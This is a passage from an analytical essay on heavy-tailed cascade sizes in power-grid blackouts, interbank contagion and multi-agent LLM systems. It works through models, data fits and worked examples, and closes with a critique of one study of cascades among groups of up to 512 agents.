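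It is hard to tell how much of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a cascade in the strict sense, because some of the early disconnections may have been common-cause failures, in which plants responded to the same high voltage and not to each other disconnecting. The investigating panel's final report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026), states that owners of some generators had no fault recordings, so the cause of those trips remains unknown. Clocks at different sites were also not synchronised closely enough to establish the exact order of events. The panel still had strong evidence of feedback, since its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

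Once the Iberian cascade was under way, it stopped only after it had blacked out the whole peninsula, as a cascade above the critical point would. But one blackout, however well investigators understand it, can't show whether the distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail, which requires statistics on many blackouts.

### The sizes of blackouts

The first widely analysed record covers North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole argued in 2004 that a time series of blackouts contains evidence of self-organized criticality (SOC). *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects exponents for this and other older records. Nesti and colleagues analysed a newer record of disturbances that US utilities report to the Department of Energy. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations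 in blackout cost* (2025) examines local grid data from five US utilities.

Some of these papers give the exponent for the probability that a blackout exceeds a given size, which is α − 1. The table gives α for all of them.

| Record | Measure of size | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy not supplied | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Europe, seven years | Energy not supplied | 1.7 |
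| Europe, seven years | Power lost | 2.1 |
| Bonneville Power Administration (US), 14 years | Restoration time | 1.84 |
| United States, 2002–2018 | Customers affected | 2.31 |
| Five US utilities, local grids | Cost to customers | 2 or less |

These differences matter for planning. A blackout ten times as large is about 20 times rarer if α = 2.31 but only five times rarer if α = 1.7. With α = 1.7, the distribution also has no finite mean.

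Part of the difference comes from whether blackout size is measured in energy or power. Energy not supplied is the power lost multiplied by how long customers went without it, so it has a heavier tail than lost power if larger blackouts also last longer. The two European exponents would be consistent if a blackout with ten times the lost power lasted nearly four times as long. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (2026) found a similar relationship in local US grids, where restoration time grew with the number of outages in an event, roughly following a power law.

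The estimate of α also depends on the fitting method. Nesti and colleagues point out that fitting a curve to all blackouts, including small ones, tends to give an α below 2, which implies an infinite mean, while methods that fit only the tail give a finite mean. The older exponents may therefore make the tail look heavier than it is.

Nesti and colleagues followed the procedure of Clauset and colleagues, and their data set is one of the better ones by that procedure's standards. It contains 1,341 blackouts, of which 448 lie above the lower limit of 140,000 customers, and the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.32. But the range is narrow, because very few blackouts reach 14 million customers, which is two orders of magnitude above the lower limit. Nesti and colleagues also report no comparison with a lognormal, and when Clauset and colleagues compared rival curves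 on blackout data, the power law did not fit clearly better than the others. It is therefore safer to call blackout sizes heavy-tailed than to say they follow a power law.

*Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that a power law was plausible for energy not supplied, power lost and restoration time, but did not describe the whole range of the data. The study found no grounds to accept that the grid was at a critical point.

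### Heavy tails in local grids

Most recent work concerns distribution grids, the local networks that carry power from substations to customers. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) found that the distribution of the number of outages in large events is approximately a straight line on a log-log plot. Cost was even harder to summarize because its fitted tail, in data from five utilities, had no finite mean. The study therefore recommends using the logarithm of cost, whose average stabilizes much faster.

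A single blackout can dominate the total hours that customers spend without power. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) notes that standard reliability indices, which add up these hours, therefore swing widely from one period to the next. It fits a power law with an upper bound, because a blackout cannot affect more customers than the utility has, and extends the fit beyond the largest event on record. The extension is uncertain, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the worst possible blackout has already happened, which is unlikely according to the study.

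These records are weaker evidence about cascades because the data from the five utilities give each outage's start time, end time and number of customers, but not which outage caused which. If a storm brings down lines in a hundred streets, the record may contain one very large event even though no failure spread, so a heavy tail could come from the weather.

Power restoration times have a heavy tail that can be explained without a cascade. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* represents the restoration time for events of a given size with a lognormal distribution. Pooling events of different sizes produces a mixture of lognormals, which reproduces the heavy tail in the data.

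### How far line outages propagate

Estimating the branching ratio m of line outages is a more direct way to study cascades. Dobson (2012) did this by fitting a branching process to a utility's outage record. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* (2018) derives a measure of propagation from the same kind of record.

These records, too, show when lines failed but seldom why, so analysts have to treat outages that are close together in time as parts of one cascade. Suppose a utility has 1,000 line outages, 200 of them caused by earlier outages. The true value of m is 0.2, and the average cascade has 1.25 outages. If the analyst also counts 200 storm outages as consequences of earlier ones, the estimate of m rises to 0.4 and the average cascade to 1.67 outages. Such an estimate measures how strongly outages cluster, and it equals m only if the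 analyst can remove the clusters with an outside cause.

Logs from AI agents would have the same problem unless the logs recorded which input each agent used. Designers of agent systems can add such records more easily than grid operators can.

A branching process at its critical point would also produce a specific exponent, 1.5. The exponent for customers, 2.31, is well above this, which Nesti and colleagues take as evidence against critical branching as an explanation of US blackouts. The older North American exponents for energy range from 1.3 to 2.0, which includes 1.5. But the 1.5 is for the number of failed components. Comparing it with exponents for energy or customers assumes that each failure cuts off roughly the same amount, which is doubtful when one line serves a village and another a large city.

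### The OPA model

OPA is the best-known attempt to explain blackout sizes by self-organized criticality. The model, named after the institutions that developed it (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research consortium PSerc and the University of Alaska), simulates a power grid on two time scales.

On the slow scale, demand for electricity grows from day to day, and lines run closer to their limits. If demand grows by 2% a year, a line with 20% spare capacity has none left after about nine years. On the fast scale, a cascade begins when a line fails at random or reaches its limit. The model recalculates the power flow, disconnects overloaded lines and repeats this until no more lines fail. After a blackout, engineers in the model upgrade the lines that were overloaded, and demand starts to use up the new capacity.

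Growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity, and upgrades prompted by blackouts add to it. When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are small and prompt few upgrades, so demand catches up. When it has very little, large blackouts prompt many upgrades. The grid should therefore settle between these extremes, near the point at which cascades of all sizes occur.

The blackout in Spain supports parts of this account. The margin that shrank there was in voltage control. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish utilities paid for, reports that high voltage had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers before the blackout, and that the number of voltage-controlling plants scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025. Afterwards, the European panel recommended a narrower voltage range and automatic controls, much like the upgrades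 in OPA. But one blackout followed by recommendations cannot show that a grid repeatedly returns to the same point.

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* notes that researchers have also validated the OPA model against real-world data. But a model can reproduce blackout sizes for the wrong reason. According to *Scale-Free Cascading Failures*, there is not enough statistical evidence that real grids show self-organized criticality (SOC). Nesti and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the case for SOC relies on indirect resemblances that do not identify the mechanism, such as similar patterns over time in simulated blackouts and in a model known to be self-organized.

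Even in models with self-organized criticality, criticality is not inevitable. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) simulated a grid that organizes itself to a critical state, then examined how well different maintenance strategies suppress large blackouts by moving the grid away from that state. The outcome depends on when and where operators add capacity, which could differ between companies.

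### Blackouts that inherit their tail from cities

Nesti and colleagues propose, more simply, that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city populations do. In their explanation, a blackout that cuts off part of a large city's supply is large because of the city's size.

In the example with five plants, the city lost 30% of its demand. A city ten times as large, with plants and lines ten times as large, would have lost the same 30%, or 3,000 MW. The sequence of failures would have been identical. In general, if one city is much larger than all the others, the model gives a blackout size of

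S = λ · y · (n − k)/n

where y is the city's demand, λ is how close to their limits the lines run, n is the number of nodes in the network, and k is the number of nodes still connected to the city at the end, including the city itself. The example has λ = 0.9, n = 6 and k = 4. Everything except y lies between fixed bounds, so S can be extremely large only if y is, and the tail of S has the same exponent as the tail of y.

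The argument extends to networks with many cities through a property of power laws called the principle of a single big jump. When a sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is extremely large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. Very large blackouts therefore tend to involve one dominant city, so the formula applies.

The US data agree well with this prediction. Nesti and colleagues estimated an exponent of 2.37 for the sizes of cities with more than about 52,500 inhabitants and 2.31 for blackout sizes. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.08, so the difference could easily be chance. In their simulations on artificial grids, blackout sizes had a power-law tail when city sizes did, but not when city sizes followed a uniform distribution.

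Simulated blackouts on a model of the German transmission grid showed no power-law tail, which Nesti and colleagues attribute to the model's small size, fewer than 600 nodes. Because the sizes of actual cities are fixed, chance enters only through where the first line fails, and the network may need about 10,000 nodes for the tail to show. But most of the blackouts split the network only once, as the theory predicts. This was true of nearly 98% of blackouts with lines at 70% of their limits, and of 90% with lines at 90%. A branching process near its critical point would instead produce large blackouts from many small losses.

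The original proof required that exactly one line be the most overloaded at each step, so it did not cover every network. *Scale-Free Cascading Failures* constructs a network in which three lines tie, then proves the result for all connected networks with at most one line between any two nodes, given a fixed rule for ties. Blackout sizes have the same tail exponent as city sizes if a cascade can cut the dominant city off from at least one other node. Otherwise, the tail is much lighter. With the exponent for US city sizes, the chance of exceeding size x then falls at least as fast as x^(−2.74) instead of x^(−1.37).

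The theorem assumes that city sizes are independent, that power flow follows a linear approximation, and that planners set each line's limit in proportion to the flow they expect. The model does not cover the Iberian blackout, because the linear approximation leaves out voltage.

### Telling the explanations apart

Blackout records support a heavy tail, and reconstructions of single events show that failures spread. Neither finding can establish self-organized criticality (SOC), because the city-size explanation accounts for both without it.

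The exponents for city sizes and blackout sizes match closely, which favours inheritance over self-organised criticality (SOC), at least when blackouts are measured by customers affected. But this is a single comparison in one country, and SOC models do not all predict the same exponent. A stronger test would compare several regions whose city sizes have different exponents. If blackouts inherit their tail from city sizes, regions with higher city-size exponents should also have higher blackout exponents.

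Counting failed lines instead of customers would also help, because city populations do not directly affect that count and a heavy tail in it would need another explanation. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* reports a discrete power law in line-outage data, which suggests that city sizes do not fully explain the heavy tails in blackout records. Storms could also produce this power law, so attributing it to cascades would require ruling them out.

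The persistence of large blackouts despite decades of investment is compatible with both OPA and the city-size model. In OPA, growing demand uses up new capacity, so large blackouts eventually return. In the city-size model, more spare capacity lowers the chance of a large blackout without changing the exponent. For example, if operators went from running lines at 90% of their limits to 70%, and cascades still split the network in the same way, blackouts of any given large size would become about 30% rarer. To tell the models apart, someone would have to hold demand steady after an upgrade and see whether the risk rose again, which no utility can do with a national grid.

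There are other candidates besides these two. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* finds that the pattern of outage durations over time fits highly optimized tolerance better than SOC, because utilities concentrate their maintenance where it does the most good. Several mechanisms may operate at once, and different ones may dominate for outage duration, customers affected and lines lost.

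Inheritance could easily occur in agent ecosystems too. If a few clients account for most of the money that agents handle, financial losses could have a heavy tail even if no error ever passed through more than two agents. An analyst who saw only the losses might wrongly conclude that the agents were near a critical point. The analyst could detect this mistake by also recording the number of agents affected and the size of each client's account.

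## What the record of interbank contagion shows

The evidence for heavy-tailed cascades is much weaker for bank failures than for blackouts, though discussions of such cascades often mention both. Banks lend to each other, so a bank that cannot repay its debts may bankrupt its lenders, who then cannot repay theirs. Researchers have found heavy tails in the sizes of loans between banks, but these chains of failures hardly appear in the historical record. Most of what we know about them comes from theory and simulation.

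### How one default leads to another

When banks owe each other money, what each of them can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out all the payments together. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

p_i = min(p̄_i, c_i − x_i + Σ_j a_ji p_j)

Here p_i is what bank i pays and p̄_i is what it owes. Its assets outside the banking network, such as mortgages, were worth c_i before a shock reduced their value by x_i. The sum is what bank i receives from other banks, where a_ji is the share of bank j's debts owed to bank i. If a bank can't pay in full, its creditors divide what it has in proportion to their claims, and its owners get nothing.

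Suppose banks A, B and C each owe 50 to depositors and 50 to another bank. A owes B, B owes C, and C owes A.

| Bank | Outside assets | Due from another bank | Debts | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 58 | 50 | 100 | 8 |
| C | 52 | 50 | 100 | 2 |

Now A loses 48 of its outside assets and has 12 left. The equations become p_A = 12 + p_C/2, p_B = 58 + p_A/2 and p_C = 52 + p_B/2. We can solve them by first assuming that C pays A in full. A then has 62 and pays all of it. B receives 31 instead of 50, so it can pay only 89. C receives 44.50 and can pay only 96.50. A therefore gets 48.25 from C instead of 50 and can pay only 60.25. If we repeat the calculation with each new figure, the payments settle at 60 for A, 88 for B and 96 for C.

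All three banks have defaulted, although only A made a loss of its own. The total loss is still 48, of which the banks' owners bear 20 and the depositors 28. The cascade therefore has a size of three if we count banks, but in money it is no larger than A's original loss.

### When more links help and when they harm

A bank that lends to many others loses little when one of them defaults, but it also has more borrowers that could default. In *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) modelled the balance between these effects. They concluded that financial systems tend to be "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion is unlikely but can spread extremely widely when it occurs.

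For example, suppose every bank has capital of 3 and has lent 20 to other banks in equal parts, and lenders recover nothing from a bank that defaults. If each bank lends to five others, one default costs each of its lenders 4 and bankrupts them. If each bank lends to ten others, one default costs each lender only 2, so most cascades stop at once. But a bank with two defaulting borrowers still loses 4 and fails. If a few weak banks fail early, many others will soon have two defaulting borrowers, and the failures will spread through the dense links to almost every bank.

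The size of the shock matters too. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that dense links make a network more stable when shocks are small, but more fragile once shocks pass a certain size. Suppose ten banks each have a net worth of 10, and a bank fails if it loses more than that. In one network, each bank has borrowed equally from the other nine. In the other, the banks form two separate groups of five, and each has borrowed equally from the other four in its group. If one bank defaults on debts of 72, each lender in the first network loses 8 and survives, while each of the four lenders in the second loses 18 and fails. If the default is 180, each lender in the first network loses 20, so all nine fail. In the second, the four lenders fail again, but the other group of five is unharmed.

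| Amount the bank fails to repay | Further failures, one network of ten | Further failures, two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 4 |
| 99 | 9 | 4 |

A loss of 45 split among nine lenders costs each of them 5, which they can bear, but split among four it costs each more than 11, which they cannot. A loss of 99 costs each of nine lenders 11, so the whole network fails, while the split network still has five healthy banks. Regulators who had seen only the smaller shock would prefer the network that does worse in the larger one. Gai and Kapadia make a similar point about the real financial system, which withstood fairly large shocks before 2007, though this was not a reliable guide to how it would fare in future.

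Neither model gives much reason to expect a power law. In a dense network, a cascade usually either stops quickly or reaches nearly every bank, so the distribution of cascade sizes has two peaks, like that of a branching process above its critical point.

Both examples also assume identical banks. *Systemic Risk* (2019), a review of network models, notes that real banks differ widely in size and number of links, and that contagion becomes more frequent in models where bank sizes follow a power law. But Karimi and Raddant's *Cascades in real interbank markets* (2013) used actual data on the network and bank sizes, and found that assuming equal banks and equal loans dramatically overestimates fragility. *Propagation of Systemic Risk in Interbank Networks* (2014) simulated networks in which the number of links follows a power law. No single default brought down a large share of the banks, partly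 because large lenders could absorb the losses. Unequal sizes can therefore increase or reduce fragility, depending on whether the large banks mainly absorb losses or cause them.

### Simulations with real exposures

Central banks and other researchers have simulated failures in real banking systems. They collect or estimate what each bank has lent to every other bank, let one bank fail, and assume that its lenders lose a fixed share of their loans to it. Any lender that loses more than its capital fails too, and the process repeats until no more banks fail.

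*Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviewed more than 15 such studies. The table gives the worst case for each of several countries, as the share of all banking assets held by banks that failed through contagion.

| Country | Worst case | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 76% | No guarantees |
| Germany | 15% | With guarantees from the state and other banks |
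| Netherlands | About 75% | All other European banks fail as if they were one bank |
| Netherlands | 7% | One Dutch bank fails |
| Belgium | 20% | One bank fails |
| Italy | 16% | One bank fails |
| United Kingdom | 16% | One bank fails |

Upper dismisses the two largest figures as impossible in practice, because the German guarantees existed at the time and the rest of Europe's banks are not a single institution. The other figures are still large, but studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little possibility of contagion.

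Some of the disagreement comes from missing data. Where researchers know only each bank's total lending, they usually assume that each bank spreads its lending as evenly as possible among the others. Real banks deal with a limited set of partners. In Italy, where the actual loans were known, assuming even lending understated the severity of contagion when lenders lost a small share of each loan and overstated it when they lost a large share. Acemoglu and colleagues' result would lead us to expect this, because even lending amounts to a denser network.

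These simulations show what could happen, but most give no probabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how often a cascade of a given size would occur. The historical record doesn't help much either. Upper knows of no bank that failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although the German bank Herstatt arguably came close in 1974. This may be because governments step in first. In one sample of 104 failures of mainly large banks, almost three quarters involved a bailout. Cascade sizes could therefore have a heavy tail that doesn't appear in the record, but the record can't be used as evidence for one.

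### How much the links add to losses

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, compared a banking system with an otherwise identical one that has no loans between banks. They built on Eisenberg and Noe's equation and derived an upper limit for the additional losses without needing to know who had lent to whom. As a share of expected losses in the unconnected system, the links add at most

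δ/(1 − β)

where δ is the highest probability that any one bank's outside losses use up its capital, and β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks.

The formula resembles the one for the average size of a cascade, with β in place of the branching ratio. If a bank falls short by 100 and β is 0.43, other banks lose at most 43. They can pass on at most 43% of that, or about 18, and so on, so the total, including the first 100, is at most about 175. As long as every bank owes part of its debts to outsiders, β is below 1 and the losses passed between banks shrink at every step.

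Glasserman and Young estimated β at 0.43 from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test. With a δ of 1%, links between banks add at most 1.75% to expected losses. If bankruptcy itself destroys another 50 cents for every dollar of shortfall, the limit rises to 4.2%.

They also found that the failure of a typical large European bank could not, through direct losses, bring down any group of banks with a combined net worth of more than 3.2 times its own. This puts a cutoff on cascade size. Even where such contagion was possible, a group of banks was usually more likely to fail from each bank's own losses than from contagion. Under one set of assumptions, Banco Santander and Société Générale were at least 6.7 times more likely to fail from their own losses than through the failure of BNP Paribas.

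But an upper limit on average losses doesn't rule out a heavy tail. If expected losses without links are 100 a year, an extra 1.75 a year could come from an event that costs 1,750 and happens once in a thousand years. The formula also assumes that the initial shocks don't have power-law tails. With independent power-law shocks, one enormous loss at one bank can be more likely than several large losses at different banks, which makes contagion relatively more important. Glasserman and Young show that contagion can become relatively less important again if the shocks tend to hit many banks together, as they often do in a crisis.

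### The sizes of interbank cascades

The most detailed attempt to measure the sizes of interbank cascades is *Network Structure and Systemic Risk in Banking Systems*. Cont, Moussa and Santos used the Brazilian central bank's records of all loans and other exposures between about 125 financial groups on six dates in 2007 and 2008. They simulated the failure of each group in turn and assumed that creditors recovered nothing in the short run, because bankruptcy proceedings take months.

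They fitted power laws to the structure of the network. The exponent α averaged 2.27 for the sizes of exposures and 2.46 for the number of institutions each group had lent to. By the standard of Clauset and colleagues, who reject a power law if p is 0.1 or less, the fit passes on five of the six dates for exposures but on only two for the number of borrowers. *Beyond the Power Law* (2014) found that a truncated power law fitted the tails of similar network data from Russia. These results describe loans and links and don't directly measure the size of cascades.

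The simulated cascades in Brazil were small. Most failures caused no others, and even the most dangerous groups brought down only three or four more on average. A count with such a narrow range cannot show a power law. The capital that other institutions lost ranged much more widely, up to about 10% of all capital in the network. Cont and colleagues call the distribution of these losses heavy-tailed, but base this only on log-log plots.

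Their plots also show only one simulated loss for each institution. The distribution of actual losses would depend on how often each institution fails, and those whose failures cause the largest losses might fail less often. Part of the tail may also come from the sizes of the debts, just as the tail in blackout sizes may come from city populations. Institutions that owed more did cause larger losses, but some caused total losses several times what they owed, so the network also contributed.

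Several theoretical models produce power laws. *A simple model of bank bankruptcies* places banks on a grid and finds that the number of failures follows a power law at the model's critical point. It compares this result with the wave of US bank failures that began in May 1932, but only qualitatively. In *Criticality in a model of banking crises*, a power law appears when the banks differ from each other by a particular amount, which depends on how closely they are linked. *Self-organized criticality in a model of collective bank bankruptcies* proposes that such a system could reach the critical point by itself. None of these results shows that real banks are near a critical point.

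No study appears to have fit a distribution to the sizes of real interbank cascades, and there would be very few cascades to fit. The available evidence supports heavy tails in the network's structure and possibly in simulated losses, but not the common claim that interbank defaults have been shown to follow a power law.

### Forced sales and runs

The 2008 financial crisis was far larger than simulations of direct lending would suggest, and it spread mainly in other ways. Upper reports that no major institution failed because of its direct exposure to the investment bank Lehman Brothers, although massive government support may explain this.

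Institutions that have no contracts with each other can still harm each other through prices. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and its lenders limit its assets to 20 times its capital. If prices fall by 2%, its assets are worth 98 and its capital falls to 3. The bank can now hold only 60 in assets, so it has to sell 38. The sale lowers prices further, so other banks with the same assets have to sell too.

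Losses can spread between funds that have not lent to each other. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) describes an example from August 2007. Some hedge funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage securities, and sold US shares. Other funds with similar quantitative strategies then suffered large losses, and some closed.

Falling valuations also brought down the insurer AIG in 2008. It had guaranteed pools of assets against losses above a threshold, and in most cases losses had not reached it. But as the guarantees became more likely to be needed, the banks that had bought them demanded collateral, which AIG could not provide. According to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, about two thirds of losses attributed to counterparty risk in 2007–2009 came from such changes in market value, and a third from defaults.

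In a run, creditors withdraw funding because they fear that others will. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100, cash of 30 and loans worth 75, but the loans would fetch only 60 in a quick sale. The bank is solvent if depositors are patient, but if they all want their money at once, it can raise only 90, and the last to withdraw will not be repaid in full. A depositor who expects a run therefore has good reason to join it.

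Lehman's bankruptcy led to a run of this kind. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that held Lehman debt, went into liquidation. Investors then withdrew from other money-market funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. Banks hoarded cash in case things got worse, and short-term lending dried up until the US Treasury guaranteed the funds. Glasserman and Young add that nobody knew who would lose money from Lehman's failure, or how much, which made lenders more cautious with everyone.

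A Swiss simulation that Upper describes shows that a loss of funding can spread much further than a chain of defaults. All banks were solvent at the start, and then each demanded immediate repayment of everything it had lent to the others. About 20% of the banks did not have enough cash. Because they defaulted, banks holding almost 90% of the system's assets could not pay on time. The banks that became insolvent held just under 5% of the assets, so the cascade would look small if measured only by insolvencies.

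Shared assets and runs combined again in 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the long-term bonds that many US banks held. In March, Silicon Valley Bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next day and closed Signature Bank two days later, after its depositors ran too. They had reason to worry even without a loan between the two banks, because both banks relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit.

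### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents that never exchange a message can still depend on the same model, data provider or market, much as the hedge funds of 2007 held the same shares. If a fault in a shared model makes all of them fail, that is a common-cause failure. It becomes contagion when each agent's response makes things worse for the others, for instance if agents repeat their requests to a slow service and slow it down further. A map of who sends messages to whom would not show this channel, just as a map of interbank loans did not show the main channels of contagion in 2008.

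Loss of trust could also spread among the operators of agents. If a company learns that an attacker controls one agent, it might suspend every agent that runs on the same model. Most of those agents would be working properly, but their tasks would go undone, and other companies that relied on them might suspend their own agents in turn. As with the money-market funds, the damage would come from uncertainty about which agents are safe. However, a bank that has sold its loans cheaply cannot get the money back, while an operator can usually switch a healthy agent back on easily, so runs on agents might be frequent but short.

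The models of direct lending carry over less well to AI agents. A bank can lose no more on a loan than it lent, and its capital absorbs part of the loss before any reaches its own creditors. These limits come from balance sheets and the law, and they are why losses shrink as they pass between banks. An agent that accepts a false figure has no capital to absorb the error, and the harm may not shrink when the agent passes the figure on. Regulators can also require banks to report their loans, but agents often depend on each other without a contract that anyone could report.

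The benefit of having many links depends on how an agent uses its sources. A bank that lends equally to nine borrowers loses only a ninth of its lending if one of them defaults. Suppose an agent has nine sources, each wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent needs all nine to be right, it fails 37% of the time. If it goes with the majority, it fails about once in 30,000 times, so more links protect it. But if all nine sources run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and every other agent that consults them is wrong at the same time.

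## Experiments that measure the size of cascades in agent systems

Software can log which agent used which input, so experiments with AI agents avoid a problem that limits blackout records. But only one study appears to have fitted distributions to the sizes of many cascades among LLM agents. It measured the agents' activity, whether correct or not, rather than their failures, and its reported statistics are inconsistent in several places. Other researchers have looked for heavy tails in the errors of single agents and single models, where nothing can spread between agents.

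### Cascades among 8 to 512 agents

Venkatesh and Cui ran about 98,000 trials with groups of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 agents. All agents in a group ran on the same model, usually GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. The groups worked on about 400 question-answering, reasoning, coding and planning tasks from four public benchmarks. They used seven communication layouts. In a chain, for example, each agent exchanges work only with its neighbours, while in a fully connected group every agent can see everyone else's work. Each run lasted 20 steps.

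The software gave each claim an identifier and recorded which earlier claims it built on, so the researchers could trace every claim back to its root. In the study's worked example, one agent proposes a line of reasoning. Agents then revise it, contradict it, refine the revision, and merge the results into an answer. Each of these four steps adds a claim with the same root, so the cascade has a size of five.

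The study used five measures of size:

| Measure | What it counts | Lower limit of fit | Largest | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction burst | Agents contradicting the same claim | 4 | 83 | 2.16 |
| Total effort | All events that descend from one root claim | 8 | 1,320 | 2.22 |
| Delegation cascade | Events that descend from one delegated subtask | 5 | 118 | 2.28 |
| Revision wave | Successive revisions of one claim | 4 | 74 | 2.41 |
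| Merge fan-in | Claims combined in one merge | 3 | 33 | 2.71 |

The largest cascade, measured by total effort, grew roughly as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, so a group with 64 times as many agents had a largest cascade about 34 times as large. The largest merge grew only as N^0.42, or about sixfold for the same increase in agents. Merging is harder to scale because an agent has to read all the claims it combines, and these agents could take in only 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

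More capable models had heavier tails. For total effort, α was 2.22 with GPT-4o-mini, 2.34 with Llama 3.1 70B and 2.74 with the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Today's best models are far more capable, so their tails might be heavier still, but the study covered only four models.

### The reinforced-routing model

Venkatesh and Cui explain the heavy tails with a model they call reinforced routing, which combines cumulative advantage with a branching process. An agent picks a claim with probability proportional to x^β, where x is the claim's past activity. Each chosen claim leads to λ new claims on average. If λ is close to 1, cascades vary widely in size, but limits on agents, context and time cut off the largest ones.

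The measured reinforcement is weak. For GPT-4o-mini, Venkatesh and Cui estimate β at 0.16, so a claim with 100 times as much past activity as another was only about twice as likely to be chosen. Work was also moderately concentrated among agents, with the busiest 10% doing 29% of it in groups of 512.

Cumulative advantage produces a power law when β is 1, but not when β is this small. Suppose a claim with activity x gains cx^β/t per action on average, where t is the number of actions so far and c is a constant. A claim that began at action s with an activity of 1 then grows according to

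x^(1−β) = 1 + (1 − β) · c · ln(t/s)

Because new claims begin at a steady rate, the share of claims larger than x is s/t, or

exp(−(x^(1−β) − 1)/((1 − β)c))

With β = 0.16, this is an exponential function of x^0.84. Such a "stretched exponential" is formally heavy-tailed, but it falls almost as fast as an ordinary exponential and much faster than a power law.

The branching half of the model doesn't match the measurements either, since all five exponents are well above the 1.5 expected from critical branching. The study reports no estimate of λ, although it could be estimated from the logs, which record how many claims each claim led to. Some combination of weak reinforcement, branching and limits on size might produce exponents between 2 and 3, but Venkatesh and Cui do not derive any exponent from their model. The evidence that agents return to popular claims is therefore stronger than the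 evidence that this behavior causes the heavy tail.

### Activity is not failure

The study's main evidence about failure is a comparison of runs by how much coordination they involved. Runs with a moderate amount succeeded most often, and 68% of the runs with the most coordination failed. These failed runs contained more contradictions and fewer merges than successful runs with as much coordination.

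Groups running on GPT-4o-mini solved 48% of their tasks overall, so about 52% of attempts failed. The most intense runs, with a 68% failure rate, were therefore about 1.3 times as likely to fail as the average run.

The comparison also does not show that large cascades cause failure, because a hard task would lead to both more discussion and more failures. Better evidence comes from an intervention called Deficit-Triggered Integration, which makes agents merge their claims when too many branches are open. It raised success rates, which suggests that unmerged branches cause some of the failures.

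An experimenter could use the same logs to measure failure cascades directly. For tasks with known answers, they could mark each claim as right or wrong and count only wrong claims that build on other wrong claims. The sizes of these smaller cascades might be heavy-tailed, or errors might die out quickly within large and mostly correct discussions.

### What the workload contributes

Larger groups also had more tasks. A language model generated additional tasks related to the benchmark tasks, and the target was one task per five agents. The formula in the study's appendix would give 5 tasks to a group of 8 agents and 105 to a group of 512. Some of the growth in the largest cascades may therefore come from the larger workload. An experimenter could separate the effects of group size and workload by giving 8 agents and 512 agents the same tasks.

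Venkatesh and Cui instead explain this growth with the formula given earlier for the largest of n observations, n^(1/(α−1)). With α = 2.22, the exponent is 0.82, close to the measured 0.85. But the formula assumes that the number of cascades grows in proportion to the number of agents and that the power law has no cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, the largest cascade would eventually grow only with the logarithm of n. The match therefore supports their explanation only if the cutoff rises with the size of the group.

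Each generated task also depended on 2.0 to 2.4 other tasks on average. An agent whose task depends on an earlier one will build on the claims made there, so a cascade can follow the tree of tasks. If a few of these trees are much larger than the rest, cascade sizes could be heavy-tailed as a result, much as blackout sizes may be heavy-tailed because city sizes are.

Venkatesh and Cui dispute this, arguing that their generator creates tasks but doesn't prescribe coordination. The dependencies are sparse and random, and the task graphs are shallow, which limits how far a cascade can spread along them. But the subtasks in their worked example include evaluating candidate solutions, refining the best ones and integrating the results, which is close to asking for contradictions, revisions and merges. The agents' shared prompt also tells them to correct each other's errors and build on useful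 earlier reasoning.

The appendix gives the average number of dependencies but no distribution of tree sizes, so readers can't check whether the heavy tail in cascade sizes is inherited from the task trees. Giving every group a task tree of the same size and shape would be one test. If cascade sizes still had a heavy tail, it would have to come from something else, such as the agents' own behaviour.

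### How well the fitted curves describe the data

Every measure except total effort covers a narrow range, with the largest value only 11 to 24 times the lower limit of the fit.

The fits would also fail the usual goodness-of-fit test. For total effort, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and the fitted one is 3.5 percentage points. If the fitted curve were correct, a sample of 123,400 cascades would rarely show a gap above 0.4 points. The other four measures have gaps of 3.9 to 5.1 points, which are also far too large to be due to chance.

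The failed check matters less than it may seem. In *powerlaw*, the paper that introduced the software package Venkatesh and Cui used, Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz (2013) point out that every real distribution fails such a check given enough data. They recommend comparing several curves to see which fits best. A gap of 3.5 points may be harmless for a rough description of ordinary cascades.

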